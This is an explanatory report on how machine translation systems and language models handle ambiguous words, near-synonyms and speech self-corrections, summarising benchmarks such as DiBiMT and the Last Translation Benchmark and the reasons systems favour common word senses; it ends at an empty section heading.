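# How machine translation handles homonyms, near-synonyms and self-corrected speech

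## What do ambiguous words, near-synonyms and self-corrections ask of a translation system?

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate from one human language into another. People use it mainly to get information in languages they cannot read. Google Translate alone translates hundreds of billions of words a day, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. Text-to-text translation turns writing in one language into writing in another. It is used for web pages and letters, and many speech systems use it to translate the transcript of a recording.

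Apart from grammar and word order, translation would be little more than looking words up if every word had one meaning, every meaning had one word, and people meant every word they said or wrote. Real texts break all three conditions. English *bass* can mean a fish or a musical instrument, which are *lubina* and *bajo* in Spanish. A dictionary lists both *Wand* and *Mauer* as German for *wall*, but *Wand* is used for walls inside a building and *Mauer* for walls outside. Someone who says "the meeting is on Tuesday, uh, I mean Thursday" names two days but means only Thursday.

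A *sense* is one of the meanings of a word. A *polysemous word* has several related senses, while a *homonym* is a word form with two or more unrelated ones. The noun *bank* is both. *One Homonym per Translation* (Hauer and Kondrak, 2019) sorts ten dictionary senses of *bank* into two unrelated groups. One includes the financial institution, its building and the funds of a gambling house, and the other includes sloping land, a long ridge and the slope in a road.

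Word history doesn't help as much as one might expect in drawing this line. The *key* that opens a lock comes from Old English, while the *key* that means a low island comes from Spanish *cayo*, so they are two words that now share a form. Both senses of *staff*, the pole and the employees, come from a single Old English word. Few speakers know either history. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines homographs as polysemous words with unrelated meanings, whereas Hauer and Kondrak use "homograph" only for homonyms that speakers pronounce differently, such as the two kinds of *bass*. "Ambiguous word" is the safer term, and it covers both homonyms and polysemous words.

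For translation, it matters less whether two senses are related than whether the other language has one word for them or two. Hauer and Kondrak's main hypothesis is that unrelated senses never share a translation. For example, Italian has *iarda* for the yard that is a unit of length, *cortile* or *giardino* for the yard behind a house, and no word that covers both. Their tests on several annotated text collections and language pairs strongly support the hypothesis. Related senses often do share a translation. German *Stelle* can mean a job or a place, and English *position* covers both, so a system can translate the word acceptably whichever sense the writer meant.

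Where the other language does force a choice, a system can make a *disambiguation error*, a translation that expresses the wrong sense. *DIBIMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of such cases. One of its sentences is "He poured a shot of whiskey", for which Italian *bicchierino* and *goccio* count as correct and *sparo* (a gunshot) and *iniezione* (an injection) as errors. Systems can also confuse related senses. In February 2023 the commercial system DeepL translated *agency* in "the best agency of instruction", where it means a way of achieving something, as *agenzia*, an office or firm. DeepL chose the more common meaning, as systems tend to when they make these errors.

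A *near-synonym* is a word that can replace another in some contexts but not in all. A system can interpret a source word correctly, even an ambiguous one, and still choose the wrong near-synonym in the target language. Martelli and colleagues fault an earlier test set, MuCoW, for treating the synonyms a dictionary lists for one concept as interchangeable translations.

In practice, the two difficulties occur together. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of *leg*, which French translates as *jambe* for a person, *patte* for an animal, *pied* for a chair and *étape* for a journey. *Patte* also translates *paw*, and *pied* also translates *foot*. Sometimes the source sentence lacks information that the target language requires. Mandarin has separate words for an older and a younger brother, *gege* and *didi*, but an English sentence about somebody's brother may not indicate which he is, in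 which case a human translator can ask.

Self-correction is a different sort of difficulty, since every word in it may be clear. A *disfluency* is an interruption in the flow of speech, such as a filled pause ("uh"), a repetition or a false start. A *self-repair* is a disfluency in which speakers correct their own words. *Artificial Disfluency Detection, Uh No, Disfluency Generation for the Masses* (2022) divides it into the withdrawn words (the reparandum), an optional editing phrase (the interregnum) and a replacement (the repair). In the sentence about the meeting, these are "Tuesday", "uh, I mean" and "Thursday". Translating all three accurately is easy enough, but it is harder to make sure the reader understands that the meeting is on Thursday.

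### How a system produces a translation

A *neural machine translation (NMT) system* is a neural network that learns to translate by training on sentences paired with their translations. In the standard design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation.

Before encoding, a program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of 8,000 to 32,000 entries. Google's system, for example, split "Jet makers feud" into "J", "et", "makers", "fe" and "ud". The encoder represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the other tokens. *Bass* therefore enters the encoder as the same token in "she landed a bass" and "she tuned the bass", but comes out as two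 different vectors. No component looks the word up in a list of senses, so any distinction the system draws between the fish and the instrument is in those vectors.

The decoder builds the translation one token at a time. At each step it takes the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already produced, and calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole translation y of a source sentence x is the product of these steps:

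P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token the decoder produces limits what can follow. In "He bought a bass", "bass" could mean the fish or the instrument. Spanish puts the article before the noun, and *lubina* (the fish) is feminine while *bajo* (the instrument) is masculine, so the decoder has nearly fixed the sense once it produces *un* or *una*, before it reaches the noun.

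Choosing the most probable token at each step can produce a poor sentence. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, *yes* is a more probable first token than *ok* (0.5 to 0.4), but the best sequence beginning with *yes* has a probability of only 0.20, compared with 0.28 for the best beginning with *ok*. Most NMT systems therefore use *beam search*, which keeps several partial translations at each step, usually five to ten, and outputs the one with the best score at the end. The reader sees only that translation and can't tell from it whether a version with *lubina* came a close second.

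Most translation set-ups also treat each sentence independently, which makes ambiguous words much harder to translate. A human reader can tell from a paragraph about a fishing trip that *bass* means the fish, but a system that receives only the sentence "He bought a bass" does not have that context.

A *large language model (LLM)* is a general text-predicting network that can translate when a user instructs it to. It also works token by token, but most LLMs have no separate encoder. The instruction, the source text and the translation so far form a single sequence, and the model calculates the next token from everything before it. The larger difference is in training. An NMT system learns from parallel text to make the target sentence probable *given the source sentence*. One collection of such text, ParaCrawl, has 223 million sentence pairs between English and 23 other languages (Jurafsky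 and Martin). An LLM learns from all kinds of text to make each token probable given the tokens before it, and translation is one of many abilities it gains this way. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, traces the ability to incidental exposure to translations in the training text, such as an English sentence next to its German version, perhaps with the names of the languages in front. Such passages are hard to keep out. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on nine languages. Its developers did not deliberately include any parallel text, but the training data still contained small amounts.

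The distinction between the two kinds of system blurs once developers fine-tune an LLM, which means training it further on parallel text. Stap did this with models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. General translation quality rose, but most of the particular strengths he tested declined, including non-literal translation of idioms and handling of whole documents. The decline began with as few as 18,000 training examples. Adding text in a single language to the training data preserved more of those strengths. A result for one LLM is therefore weak evidence about another with a different training history.

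### From recording to transcript to translation

Speech translation systems follow one of two designs, both defined in *SpeechT* (2025). An *end-to-end* system uses one model for the whole process. A *cascaded* system uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the recording and a text-to-text system to translate the transcript. Cascades remain competitive. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (Züfle, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on English telephone conversations, and the cascades, which included the open models Tower and Llama, scored well above systems that worked directly from the audio. The main measure rewarded systems for keeping the hesitations, which may have favoured those that work from a transcript.

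In a cascade, the translator never receives the sound, so the recogniser has to choose between *homophones*, words that sound alike but are spelled differently, such as *cellar* and *seller*. French *leur* and *leurs* are a hard case. In *Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Systems for Conversational Speech* (2022), human listeners wrote the right form in 25 of 30 sentences, while Apple's Siri got 10 right and confused the two in 17. Siri also turned *On leur a parlé* ("we spoke to them") into *On aura parlé* ("we will have spoken"). A text-to-text system that receives the second sentence can translate it correctly and still be wrong about what the speaker said.

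Chinese, which is rich in homophones, shows how much recognition errors can harm translation. *Modeling Homophone Noise for Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports an experiment that replaced roughly a tenth of each source sentence with wrong homophones to imitate an imperfect speech recogniser. The average score of an ordinary NMT system fell from 44.20 to 32.17. That system is old and the errors were artificial, but even a better translator would have to guess the original words, because the errors occur before translation starts. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) argues that recognisers have a poorer grasp of language patterns than translation models, so they struggle to select the best of several similar-sounding transcripts. It reports that giving the translator several candidates instead of one improved the result.

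Transcribing speech removes the intonation and timing that help listeners notice self-corrections. *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers* describes an experiment in which people recognised that a repair was under way in 66.5% of cases before they could recognise the first word after the break, which suggests that they were using the melody and timing of the speech. *Giving Attention to the Unexpected* (2019) likewise finds that intonation and rhythm mainly help to locate the point at which the speaker breaks off. A transcript keeps the wording, which can still mark a correction. In "on Tuesday, I mean on Thursday", the repeated "on" signals that the second phrase replaces the first. Speakers who drop a sentence and start a new one leave no such parallel, so the text alone offers few clues.

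The transcript determines how much of the correction reaches the translator. A *verbatim* transcript keeps every "uh" and every withdrawn word, while an *intended* transcript keeps only what the speaker settled on. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) points out that developers usually train recognisers on a mixture of the two without marking which is which. OpenAI's Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of such material, may leave disfluencies out, transcribe them inconsistently or insert ones that nobody uttered. For the sentence about the meeting, the worst transcript would drop "uh, I mean" but keep both days, leaving "The meeting is on Tuesday Thursday". With no sign of a correction left, a translator could reasonably render this as two meetings.

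Punctuation is often missing as well. Chongbang, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT*, built a Nepali-to-English cascade around a recogniser that outputs unpunctuated text. Removing the punctuation from written test sentences cut the translation score by a relative 20.7%. In the full pipeline, a small model that restored commas and full stops before translation raised the score from 31.48 to 36.38. The 300 test sentences were written for the test and read aloud, so they contain no natural self-corrections. The loss is probably worse for spontaneous speech, because the commas around "I mean" are among the few written marks that separate a correction from the rest of the sentence.

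### How researchers score translations

Many scores depend on a *reference translation*, a human translation of the same text with which a program compares the system's output.

*Overlap scores* measure how much of the output's wording also occurs in a human reference translation. chrF counts shared sequences of characters, and BLEU counts shared sequences of one to four words. Both therefore fall when the output uses a good synonym that is not in the reference.

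*Learned scores* such as COMET come from a neural network trained on many human quality ratings to predict the rating a person would give. They depend more on similarity of meaning than of spelling. One version, COMET-Kiwi, does *quality estimation*, which means it predicts quality without a human reference translation.

In *human error annotation*, people mark the errors in a translation and label each by type and often by severity. This shows what went wrong and where, which a single score cannot do, but it takes far more time and money than scoring translations with a program.

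Readers who do not know the target language sometimes do a *back-translation check*, translating the output back into their own language to see whether the meaning has changed. Engineers use "backtranslation" for an unrelated technique that creates extra sentence pairs for training.

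## How often do systems mistranslate ambiguous words?

One wrong noun in a long sentence barely changes an overlap score such as BLEU, so researchers build special test sentences for ambiguous words. On DiBiMT, the most thorough of these tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose a wrong sense in 29% of the translations that the test could classify, and Google Translate in 43%. Both figures describe the systems as they were in 2023 and 2024. The test sentences are much harder than ordinary text, where the error rate is almost certainly lower.

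Earlier tests had found a problem but measured it less well. In *Handling Homographs in Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Lu and Neubig (2017) had a neural system of that time translate English news into German, French and Chinese. They scored each English word by comparing its translation with a human one. Words with more senses in the Cambridge dictionary scored lower in all three languages. The system translated "charges" in "Charges against four other men were found not proven" with a Chinese word for fees, and "room" in a sentence about a couch that "takes up a lot of room" as *chambre*, French for bedroom. Wrong senses may not explain the whole drop, because words with many senses often also have many acceptable translations, and the comparison counted a good synonym as an error.

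ContraWSD, another test set from 2017, avoided this problem by having systems score translations instead of producing them. Each of its roughly 14,000 German examples came with a correct English or French translation and copies of that translation in which a word for the wrong sense replaced the right one. A system passed if it gave the correct version the highest probability. Martelli and colleagues object that a system might never produce any of these sentences on its own, and that it might give an altered sentence a low score because it is clumsy, not because its meaning is wrong. In 2019, MuCoW extended the method to 16 translation directions and more than 200,000 sentence pairs. Building it automatically made this size possible but introduced errors from the underlying dictionaries.

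### How DiBiMT works

Martelli and colleagues wanted systems to translate freely and people to decide which answers are right. They began with example sentences from Wiktionary and from WordNet, an English dictionary database that ranks the senses of each word. They discarded cases in which one word in the target language covers two senses of the English word. Six annotators reviewed the remaining 948 sentences and rejected about 30%, keeping only those that made the ambiguous word's meaning clear without further context and did not use the word as part of an idiom.

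That left 667 English sentences, which contain 358 different ambiguous words in 525 senses. Each system translates them into Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Russian, Slovene and Spanish. Each sentence has a list of good translations of the ambiguous word and a list of bad ones for every language. The first drafts of these lists came from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. The annotators removed almost 60% of the translations it suggested as good, and they added about two-thirds of the words on the final good lists.

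For *shot* in "He poured a shot of whiskey", the good list for German includes *Gläschen* (little glass) and *Schlückchen* (little sip), and the bad list includes *Schlag* (a blow) and *Injektion*. After the system has translated the whole sentence, a program reduces each word of the output to its dictionary form and searches both lists for it. Suppose that the output is *Er schenkte ein Gläschen Whiskey ein*. The program finds *Gläschen* and records a good translation. If *Injektion* stands in its place, the program records a bad one. If the system writes only *Er schenkte Whiskey ein* ("he poured whiskey"), nothing matches, and the sentence drops out of the calculation. So does the occasional output, about one in a hundred, that matches both lists. The accuracy of a system is then

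accuracy = good ÷ (good + bad)

### Results for the systems of 2023 and 2024

Martelli and colleagues tested 22 systems. The table shows ten of them, with accuracy averaged over the target languages each system supports. The last column gives the approximate share of all outputs that contained a word from the bad list. It is approximate because it is calculated from the other two columns, which are averages.

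| System | Type | Accuracy (%) | Outputs on neither list (%) | Known wrong sense, share of all outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | LLM | 71.1 | 25.2 | 22 |
| Gemma2-9B | LLM | 69.8 | 36.6 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM | 67.3 | 27.9 | 24 |
| DeepL | commercial translator | 65.7 | 15.3 | 29 |
| Tower-7B | LLM fine-tuned for translation | 60.6 | 42.8 | 23 |
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | open NMT | 57.8 | 33.4 | 28 |
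| Google Translate | commercial translator | 56.9 | 15.6 | 36 |
| OPUS, one model per language pair | open NMT | 36.0 | 26.4 | 47 |
| M2M100, 418 million parameters | open NMT | 25.8 | 33.1 | 50 |
| OPUS, one model for many languages | open NMT | 20.1 | 52.2 | 38 |

The three most accurate systems are general LLMs not fine-tuned for translation. Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, is small enough to run on a single good graphics card but scored within two points of GPT-4. Gemma-7B, a model of similar size from the previous generation, scored only 46.8%. Both models date from 2024, so figures like these go out of date quickly. The older and smaller NMT systems (the OPUS, M2M100 and MBart50 families) scored between 20% and 36%, so when they produced a word on either list, it was usually the wrong one.

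Accuracy also varies a good deal by target language. DeepL reached 81.9% into German but 52.4% into Dutch. Across all systems, Russian had the highest average (56.5%) and Dutch the lowest (38.9%). The supply of training text does not seem to explain much of this variation, since there is plenty of Dutch text, and M2M100 was more accurate in Slovene than in German, which has far more training text.

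On average, 38% of outputs matched neither list and were excluded from the accuracy scores, so those scores depend heavily on which words the lists include. After a first round of testing, annotators read the unmatched outputs of seven systems and added the words they found to the lists. The average share of unmatched outputs fell from 58% to 38%, and average accuracy rose from 28.5% to 48.1%, although the systems had not changed.

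The gain was just as large for systems whose outputs the annotators had not read, such as GPT-4, which rose from 48.7% to 71.1%. As a share of all its outputs, GPT-4's known good translations rose from about 22% to 53%, while its known bad ones stayed at 22% or 23%. Nearly all the outputs newly recognised by the longer lists were therefore correct, which suggests that many of the outputs still unmatched are correct too. Some are wrong, because outputs that leave out the ambiguous word or use a meaningless invented one also match neither list, and the small LLMs often produced these.

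GPT-4's true share of correct translations is between 53%, if every unmatched output is wrong, and 78%, if every one is right. For DeepL, the range is 56% to 71%. Because the ranges overlap, DiBiMT gives only moderate support for ranking GPT-4 above DeepL, but it does show that both were well ahead of the small NMT systems.

These numbers don't show how often systems mistranslate ambiguous words in everyday text, even for 2023. The average ambiguous word in DiBiMT has between ten and eleven senses. Only 11% of the sentences use a word in its most common sense, and 27% use it in a sense that ranks ninth or lower. In ordinary writing, by contrast, a few senses of each word account for most of its uses. DiBiMT's sentences are also short and stand alone, so a system cannot use the rest of a document to work out the meaning.

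### Rare senses

DiBiMT is more useful for showing which ambiguous words cause trouble. Martelli and colleagues ranked the senses of each word by how often they occur in SemCor, a collection of English texts in which people have marked the sense of each word. On average, accuracy was 34.5 points lower on sentences that use a sense ranked ninth or lower than on sentences that use the most common sense.

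The number of senses a word has matters less. Accuracy was 22.6 points lower for words with 14 or more senses than for words with fewer than six. In 2024, the ten most accurate systems lost 17.2 points, while the others lost 27.0. The better systems had a much smaller advantage with rare senses, where the two groups' losses differed by only about five points.

A second score, called Sense Frequency Influence, builds rarity into the result. If μ is the rank of the sense (1 for the commonest), then

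SFI = Σ μ × good(μ) ÷ Σ μ × (good(μ) + bad(μ))

where good(μ) and bad(μ) are the numbers of good and bad translations for senses of that rank. A sentence that uses a ninth-ranked sense thus counts nine times as much as one that uses the commonest. GPT-4 drops from 71.1% to 64.4% on this measure and DeepL from 65.7% to 54.7%, which is a clearer difference between the two than plain accuracy gives.

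When systems chose a wrong sense, it was more common than the correct one in 76% of cases, and it was the word's most common sense in 51%. For example, many systems translated *call* in "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow" as naming or contacting, when it means stopping there. Some of this would happen by chance, because most of the sentences use fairly rare senses, so even a random error would often land on a more common one. If a word has ten or eleven senses and the sentence uses the fifth most common, a random wrong guess would be a more common sense a little under half the time and the most common sense about one time in ten. The observed figures are well above that, though they are slightly inflated because, when a wrong word expressed several senses, the researchers counted the most common one.

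Systems translated ambiguous nouns and verbs with almost equal accuracy (47.8% and 48.8%). When they made errors, they chose the single most common sense more often for nouns (55% of errors) than for verbs (45%). Verbs have more senses on average, so there are more common ones to choose from.

### Ambiguous words in Arabic and Chinese

DiBiMT's sentences are all in English. Heteronyms, words that share a spelling but differ in pronunciation and meaning, are more common in Arabic than in English because Arabic writers normally leave out the short vowels. For example, the letters k-t-b can spell *kataba* (he wrote) or *kutub* (books), and readers use the context to decide. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on Arabic Lexical Ambiguities* (Aldawsari, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini with Google Translate and SYSTRAN, a long-established translation program, on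 Arabic homonyms, heteronyms and polysemous words. The two LLMs' translations were substantially more accurate and intelligible. GPT-4 also leads Google Translate on DiBiMT, by 14 points.

*Zero-Shot and Fine-Tuned Evaluation of Generative LLMs for Arabic Word Sense Disambiguation* (Noureldien, Mohamed and Attallah, 2025) found that GPT-4o picked the right sense of an Arabic word from its context with 79% accuracy when it had no examples to learn from. The test didn't measure translation, and a model can identify a sense but still lack a good word for it in the target language.

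*DITING* (2025) scores translations of Chinese web novels on six kinds of difficulty, including ambiguous words. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored highest on ambiguous words, with 5.52 and 5.50, and both scored lower on idioms (5.14 and 5.04). An evaluator built on another LLM assigned the scores, so they are useful for comparing systems but cannot be converted into a number of errors.

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several translations of the same sentence. Its measure, semantic entropy, is higher the more the translations differ in meaning. In both of its data sets and for every model, translations of ambiguous sentences differed more than translations of unambiguous ones. These differences are not necessarily errors, because a sentence that really has two readings can have two defensible translations, whereas each DiBiMT sentence has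 one right reading. Sometimes the English can keep the ambiguity, for instance by leaving a pronoun as vague as it was in the Chinese.

### The systems of 2026

The Last Translation Benchmark is the largest recent collection of translation failures. It has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, mostly short texts of about 20 words, with a few images, audio clips and videos. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) assembled it between May and September of that year from examples submitted by volunteers, who became co-authors once they had ten accepted.

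A contributor writes a source text and a correct translation of it. Up to ten systems then translate the text, and the contributor writes one or more rules that a correct translation must satisfy. For an English text about submitting a research paper, for example, the German must use *Artikel* or the loanword *Paper*, and not *Papier*, which means the material. An LLM then checks every translation against the rules. The organisers accept the example only if the human translation passes and at most two of the automatic ones do. A reviewer who knows both languages must also agree that an expert translator could have translated the text correctly with the same information. The guidelines therefore rule out "We looked for a match", which nobody could translate with confidence, but allow "We wanted to start a fire so we looked for a match".

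Two linguists devised labels for the sources of difficulty, and an LLM applied them to the whole collection, labelling 946 examples (27%) as involving polysemy. Only metaphors and cultural references were more common. In the example about research papers, most systems wrote *Papier*. In a Catalan audio clip, the speaker compares *el nou contractat*, the new hire, to a melon that nobody has cut open yet. Gemini 3.5 Flash translated this as "The new contract is a headache to open". Evidently, a 2026 system can still mistranslate a word whose meaning depends on the subject of the text or on its role in the sentence. *DMDTEval* (Man, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate test set for words whose meaning changes between subject fields, covering four language pairs and 13 fields.

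One of the plainest examples in the collection is an English sentence for translation into Czech: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The record is a men's record, so the nurses must be men, but the usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means sister. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used its plural, *sestry*. Google's version also leaves out the word for medical, so it could be read as a sentence about two sisters. The human translator used *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. This is not strictly a disambiguation error, because *nurse* has only one relevant sense here. It resembles the problem of translating *brother* into Mandarin, where the translator has to choose between older and younger, except that here the word *men's* shows which gender to use.

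Zouhar and colleagues ran 29 systems on a subset of 911 text-only examples. The table gives the share of examples whose translation satisfied every rule, as checked by Google's open model Gemma 4.

| Translator | Examples passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0 |
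| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Google Translate | 2.9 |
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | 2.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 56% mistranslation rate applies only to this collection. The organisers kept an example only when most systems had failed on it, which determines much of the result. If ten systems try each example and at most two may pass, their average pass rate cannot exceed about 20%, however good they are. The ten systems that contributors saw on the platform average 15%. The 911 examples are also a selection of the hardest. Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test.

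A failure rate cannot be calculated from a collection of failures without knowing how many texts the systems translated correctly during collection. Contributors made an average of ten attempts for every example they submitted, but this does not imply a failure rate of one in ten, because they were looking for failures and learned from each attempt what to try next.

The same 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 model scored 57.8% on DiBiMT and 2.1% on the Last Translation Benchmark, which shows how much the choice of test matters. The tests differ in more than how strictly they selected their examples, because the Last Translation Benchmark also includes slang, puns and many more languages. For the same reason, the pass rates above are not scores for ambiguous words alone.

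The results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3 are more informative because contributors did not see these systems, so nobody chose examples for defeating them. Both still failed on about four in five. When the researchers put the contributors' rules into the prompt, the average pass rate of the LLMs rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some of those rules nearly state the answer, but the size of the increase suggests that the models can usually produce a correct translation and fail because they don't detect the difficulty in the sentence.

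Strong systems can do better on ordinary text. Zouhar and colleagues quote a typical test sentence about a racehorse that was "travelling beautifully". Google Translate used the Czech verb for making a journey, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both correctly wrote that the horse ran beautifully, a fairly rare sense of "travel". This is only one sentence, but the result fits the ranking in the table.

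LLMs still struggle with less frequent homonyms, according to *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026), though it tested whether models could identify senses, not translate them. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-5.5, translated 150 everyday nouns, such as the word for programmer, from Mandarin into English. The models gave a noun's usual English translation 85.6% of the time in sentences that suited the noun, and 71.0% of the time in sentences that suited a different kind of thing, such as one describing a programmer as ripe.

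Wu and colleagues then made nouns ambiguous by stating in the prompt that they had a second meaning, for instance that the word for programmer also means apple. The models adopted the new meaning for 79.0% of the rarer nouns and 70.9% of the common ones, so familiarity with a word's usual meaning still affected the choice in 2026, by about eight percentage points in this experiment.

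## Why do systems choose the common meaning, and do context and reasoning correct it?

During training, a translation system learns how common each sense of an ambiguous word is and which words tend to appear near each sense. When frequency and context favor different senses, the system often chooses the more common one, even if the context would be clear to a human reader.

No component of a system does this as an explicit calculation, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the context has to overcome:

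odds of the rare sense = (rare uses ÷ common uses) × context factor

The context factor is how many times more likely the surrounding words are if the writer means the rare sense rather than the common one. Suppose a word's common sense makes up 95% of its uses, its rare sense makes up 5%, and the context factor is 10. The odds of the rare sense are then (5 ÷ 95) × 10, or about 0.53 to 1, which is a probability of 34%. A system that outputs the most probable translation will therefore choose the common sense. It would choose the rare sense only if the context factor were above 19, or above 99 if the rare sense made up 1% of uses.

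A translation doesn't show whether the chosen word had a probability of 66% or 99.9%. An LLM can also pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. At 66%, it would then give the rare sense in about one run in three, so translating the sentence again may reveal the uncertainty.

The target language can also favor the common meaning, because a system assigns probabilities to words, not meanings. For example, the context may make the rare meaning 60% likely. If the target language has two equally good words for it, each may get 30%, so the only word for the common meaning is the most likely at 40%.

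Favouring a word's most common meaning works well for most text. In the example above, a system that always did so would be right 95 times out of 100, so training does little to discourage it. Martelli and colleagues report that always choosing the most common meaning is right 60.9% of the time on a standard collection of English test sentences. On DiBiMT's sentences, which mostly use rarer meanings, it is right 12.8% of the time, slightly less often than picking a meaning at random (15.2%).

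Human readers also favour common senses, but they get much more out of the context than systems do. Anyone who reads that a ship will call in Honolulu knows that ships don't make phone calls, so the context strongly favours the meaning "stop at a port". A system has to learn how strongly context favours a meaning from which words appear together in its training text, and those patterns can mislead it.

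### Misleading neighbours in the training text

Google Translate rendered "spring" in "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" as *Quelle*, the German word for a water source, even though the year shows that "spring" means the season. It translated the sentence correctly when "hot" was removed. The example comes from *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, in which Emelin, Titov and Sennrich tested whether such errors can be predicted from the training text alone.

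They trained NMT systems of three designs to translate English into German, once on film subtitles and once on news. For every ambiguous noun, they counted which English words occurred near it when the German translation expressed a given sense. Near *spring* as a season, the most frequent were "summer", "winter" and "come". Near *spring* as a water source, they were "hot", "water" and "find". The pull of a sentence towards a sense is the average of these counts over all its words:

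pull(sentence, sense) = Σ count(word, sense) ÷ number of words in the sentence

The researchers then subtracted the pull towards the correct sense from the strongest pull towards a wrong one. The difference predicted errors well in all six systems. When a sentence that a system mistranslated was paired with one it translated correctly, the mistranslated sentence had the stronger wrong pull roughly 85% of the time. Sentence length did not predict errors, so extra words alone did not help.

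This measure combines frequency and context, because a common sense has larger counts with almost every neighbouring word. Emelin and colleagues also tried a version that divides out how common each word and each sense is, leaving only the association between them. It predicted errors slightly less well in all six systems, as expected if frequency matters in addition to context. They also selected the 3,000 test sentences with the strongest pull towards the wrong sense and the 3,000 that used the rarest senses. The two selections shared 73% of their sentences for subtitles and 64% for news.

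On randomly chosen test sentences, the systems translated up to 96% of the ambiguous nouns correctly. On the sentences that pulled most strongly toward the wrong meaning, the best design got 77% to 82% right, and error rates were up to 6.1 times as high as on random sentences. The 96% usefully complements DiBiMT's much lower figures because it comes from ordinary subtitles and news, and from systems that were modest even by 2020 standards.

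The most direct evidence that neighbouring words cause errors comes from an experiment that changed sentences by one adjective. A system correctly translated the car's boot in "opens the boot" as *Kofferraum*, but in "opens the large boot" it wrote *Stiefel*, the footwear. Likewise, "bugs" was translated as the German for errors in "worked out all the bugs" and for beetles in "worked out all the nasty bugs". Across 10,000 sentences altered with the adjectives most likely to mislead, between 4.6% and 24.4% went from a correct translation to the predicted wrong one, depending on the system. Two bilingual judges made mistakes on about 11% of the altered sentences and about the same share of unaltered difficult ones, so the adjectives did not confuse people.

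Chance partly determines which sentences a system mistranslates. Of the alterations that caused errors, two systems that differed only in the random numbers used to start training shared only 25% for subtitles and 12% for news. A user therefore cannot assume that two systems will make the same mistake.

### Where an NMT system loses the sense

An error could arise in the encoder, if its vectors fail to separate the senses, or in the decoder, if it ignores a distinction the vectors contain. Martelli and colleagues tested this on ten open NMT systems. They froze each encoder and trained a small classifier to name the sense of an ambiguous word from its vectors alone. The classifier's accuracy correlated very closely with how accurately the whole system translated ambiguous words (r = 0.95), although some of that correlation would arise because better systems tend to be better at everything.

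In the M2M100 models, the classifier identified the right sense more often than the translations expressed it, so the decoders evidently did not use all the information the encoders supplied.

Larger encoders separated rare senses better, but training mattered as much as size. Within the NLLB-200 family, the classifier's accuracy on DiBiMT's sentences rose from 39.7% for the smallest model to 53.3% for the largest. The larger M2M100 model reached only 33.0%, although it has more parameters than the smallest NLLB-200 model. BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words in English text, without any translations, reached 46.7% and beat most of the translation encoders. Training on large amounts of ordinary text seems to help models tell senses apart, which may partly explain why general LLMs lead on DiBiMT.

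Training one system on many languages can make it worse at translating ambiguous words. The OPUS family includes separate models for each language pair and one multilingual model of similar size and identical design, trained, as far as Martelli and colleagues could establish, on the combined data. The separate models translated ambiguous words more accurately in all seven languages compared, with 34.9% against 21.1% for German and 34.5% against 9.8% for Chinese. The researchers call the effect "budgeting", meaning that a model with limited capacity loses rare senses to make room for more languages. NLLB-200 covers 200 languages and was still the most accurate open NMT system on the test, so enough capacity and good training can make up for the loss.

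Beam search might also contribute by discarding the right translation too early. An experiment tested this by letting nine models keep up to 100 candidates. The table shows accuracy on DiBiMT for five of the models. The last column shows what accuracy would be if a correct translation were chosen whenever the list of 100 contained one.

| Model | One candidate (%) | Model's own choice from 100 (%) | Perfect choice from 100 (%) |
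|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS, one model for many languages | 19.9 | 20.9 | 25.8 |
| M2M100, small | 24.7 | 24.9 | 37.6 |
| OPUS, one model per language pair | 35.0 | 35.8 | 57.3 |
| MBart50 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 50.3 |
| NLLB-200, best model in this experiment | 52.4 | 54.0 | 68.2 |

A wider search barely helped when the model chose the translation. When a perfect judge chose instead, accuracy rose by about 15 points on average, so the models often could produce the right word but gave a wrong one a higher probability. This somewhat overstates the models' ability, because one correct translation in a hundred attempts may be luck. Even so, the result fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, in which the rare sense has some probability but less than the common one. Searching harder for the most probable translation doesn't fix the error, because it finds the same wrong word.

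### What happens inside an LLM

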